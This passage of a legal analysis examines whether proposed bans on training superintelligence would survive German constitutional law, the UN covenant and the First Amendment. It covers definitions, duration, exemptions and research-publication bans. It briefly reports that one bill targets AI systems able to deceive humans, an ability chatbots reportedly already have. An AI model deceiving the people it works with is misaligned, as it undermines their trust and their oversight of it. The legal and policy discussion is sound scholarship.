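A German court might try to save the statute by reading it narrowly. It could interpret "public acceptance" as a duty to consult people and take their objections about danger seriously, much as the Federal Constitutional Court narrowed the Hessian duty to consider the consequences of research. On this reading the statute would probably be constitutional, but the public would no longer have a veto.

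German crop law gives consent a limited role. Farmers who plant modified crops may skip precautions that protect only a neighbour's economic interests if the neighbour agrees in writing. Failing to answer an enquiry within a month also counts as agreement. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld these rules. A neighbour's refusal keeps the precautions in place but doesn't stop the planting. Under statute D, by contrast, a refusal stops the project, and people who never thought about the project could count against it.

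Supporters might reply that a superintelligence would affect everyone, so everyone counts as a neighbour. This is a good reason to consult widely, and perhaps to impose strict precautions, but it doesn't explain why the public's refusal should have a more drastic effect than the neighbouring farmer's.

The Sanders data centre draft would require later laws to let affected communities approve or reject a data centre. This resembles statute D, but many of the problems the draft addresses are local, such as noise, water and electricity bills, and planning law often lets communities decide about local burdens. People living near a data centre, however, bear no more of the danger from a model trained there than people on another continent.

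### The UN covenant and the First Amendment

Statute A fits Article 4 of the UN covenant fairly well, since it is a law that identifies a danger and includes a way to get permission. Statute B could comply if the state kept revising it as the evidence changed. Statutes C and D would probably fail because researchers couldn't foresee what the law would allow.

In the United States, the result depends mostly on whether training a model is speech. If it is conduct, Congress needs only a rational reason, and all four statutes might survive a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court's Eastlake ruling on land-use referendums could then support even statute C. If training is speech, statute A has to include the safeguards required for licences, statute B comes close to a prior restraint, and statutes C and D fail because a right to speak can't depend on the audience's approval.

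In either case, Mark and Scher point out, Congress would have to pass a new law, because the "major questions doctrine" stops agencies from claiming powers of great importance without clear authority from Congress. They also advise lawmakers to specify what a laboratory is entitled to and from what point, so that the authority knows when it owes the laboratory fair procedures. Statute A can do this easily, but Statute C can't, because nobody knows in advance when a right to train would begin.

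| Statute | German law | UN covenant | First Amendment, if training is speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: expert finding | Probably survives if the standard is attainable and a court can review refusals | Probably compatible | Could survive with clear standards and prompt decisions |
| B: vote of parliament | Could survive while the danger is serious and no reliable safety test exists | Compatible if the state reviews it regularly | Doubtful; close to a prior restraint |
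| C: fixed level of support | Probably fails; a referendum would also need a constitutional amendment | Probably incompatible | Fails |
| D: licence with public acceptance | Probably fails unless a court reduces "acceptance" to consultation | Probably incompatible | Fails |

### Is "strong public buy-in" definite enough?

A law can use broad terms if courts and officials know how to apply them. In the crop case, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted vague requirements about growers' suitability, some of them familiar from the law on pub licences, because long practice had clarified their meaning. It thought ordinary methods of interpretation could define others, such as "skills" and "equipment". "Strong public buy-in" has no comparable history of legal use, so a judge would have to guess whether "strong" means 55% or 75%, and whether someone who reluctantly tolerates superintelligence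 has bought into it.

Writing 60% into the statute solves that problem, but support could change during a large training run, which can last for months. The drafters would have to say whether the ban returns if support falls from 61% at the start to 58% by the end. This matters especially if breaking the law is a crime, because Article 103(2) of the Basic Law allows punishment only for acts that a sufficiently clear law had already made criminal. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

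The definition of superintelligence may be just as troublesome. The Sanders and Casar bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to. By late 2026 a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet this description. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, which chatbots already have.

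A limit on computing power is a cruder measure of danger, but developers can calculate in advance whether they will exceed it, which is a considerable advantage in a criminal law.

### Can a ban last indefinitely?

Germany's open-ended ban on most embryo research rests on a moral view that new data are unlikely to refute, but a ban on superintelligence would rest on a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, so a court would want to know how parliament plans to check whether the halt is still necessary.

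Under the Kalkar ruling, parliament may have to reconsider its decision to ban training. If parliament ignored convincing evidence that training had become safe, a laboratory could ask an ordinary court to rule that the training may proceed. A court convinced that the ban had become unconstitutional would have to refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

An automatic end date has two risks, although it looks milder. If parliament was deadlocked when the date arrived, dangerous training would become legal by default. Politicians could also keep extending the date, as they have with Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops. A duty to publish the evidence and debate it every two years would probably work better, because the ban would stay in force but the government would have to keep justifying it with current facts.

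The ban could also make that evidence harder to obtain. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and he hopes that advanced AI systems will help find a solution. If those systems are needed, a complete halt would delay the solution as well as the danger. Supporters of a halt would answer that it is reckless to build a dangerous system in the hope that it will show people how to control it. A court cannot settle this dispute and would probably defer to parliament as long as some safety research could continue.

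### Would an exemption for universities or safety research save the ban?

In the crop case, the Federal Constitutional Court allowed stricter duties for commercial growers partly because they usually plant modified crops on a larger scale. A legislature could similarly exempt universities from an AI ban because they rarely train very large models.

But a limit on computing power already allows small models. A separate exemption for universities would matter only to a university that exceeded the limit, and its model would be as dangerous as a company's. Companies could then complain of unequal treatment and ask whether parliament believed in the danger. They might also move their largest training runs to a friendly university.

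An exemption for safety research is more useful but harder to define, as Christiano's own work shows. He invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, while leading OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. The technique made models easier to control, and it also helped turn them into products like ChatGPT that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. An official deciding in advance whether to exempt this research would have had good reasons for either answer.

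A legislature could avoid the problem by listing permitted activities, such as studying how existing models work or testing them for dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues would similarly preserve access to current AI and restrict only research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines enforcement. These exceptions would help statutes A and B by reducing the burden on science, but they can't rescue statute C, which would still forbid safe projects without a constitutional reason.

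### Should a ban include research on algorithms?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make the strongest case for restricting more than training runs. They believe that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, explains why they would also make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms.

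Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with a 2017 paper describing an algorithm that made it practical to train language models on specialised commercial chips. A similar advance might make powerful AI trainable on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then have to monitor far more people to prevent superintelligence, and the attempt would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares regret concluding that publication should be banned, and they admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. But they expect that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

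The argument identifies a weakness in statute A, because a limit on computing power protects people less and less as algorithms improve. But the 2017 paper is an awkward example for a legislator, because a ban narrow enough to spare ordinary computer science would probably have missed it. The paper tested its algorithm mainly on translation, and it would have been hard to tell from it that the work would lead to today's AI.

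Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, makes the opposite case in an article for The Dispatch, which ITIF summarised in December 2025. He argues that proposals to ban superintelligence rest on speculation and that countries which restrict inquiry fall behind. He thinks a ban would break with the American tradition of protecting the freedom "to think and innovate". He would monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead of "outlawing the advancement of knowledge itself". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that the same AI that could help design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine, perhaps one that worked against all such threats.

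Losing a possible vaccine would be a serious loss, and a court would have to consider it in the last step of the proportionality test. Castro's point about freedom of thought applies much better to a ban on publishing algorithms than to a limit on computing power. Under statute A, researchers could still develop a theory, publish it and test it on small models. They would lose only the knowledge that comes from very large experiments. Castro's preferred remedies also work mainly after something has gone wrong. They may be good enough for an AI system that gives bad financial advice, but they would come too late if the first serious accident were irreversible.

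The publication ban is also the hardest part of this programme to defend in court, because scientific freedom in Germany covers publishing and an American court would probably treat the ban as a prior restraint. A legislature might still be able to suppress a specific finding, such as a method for training a dangerous model on a home computer, if it could show what the method would let people do.
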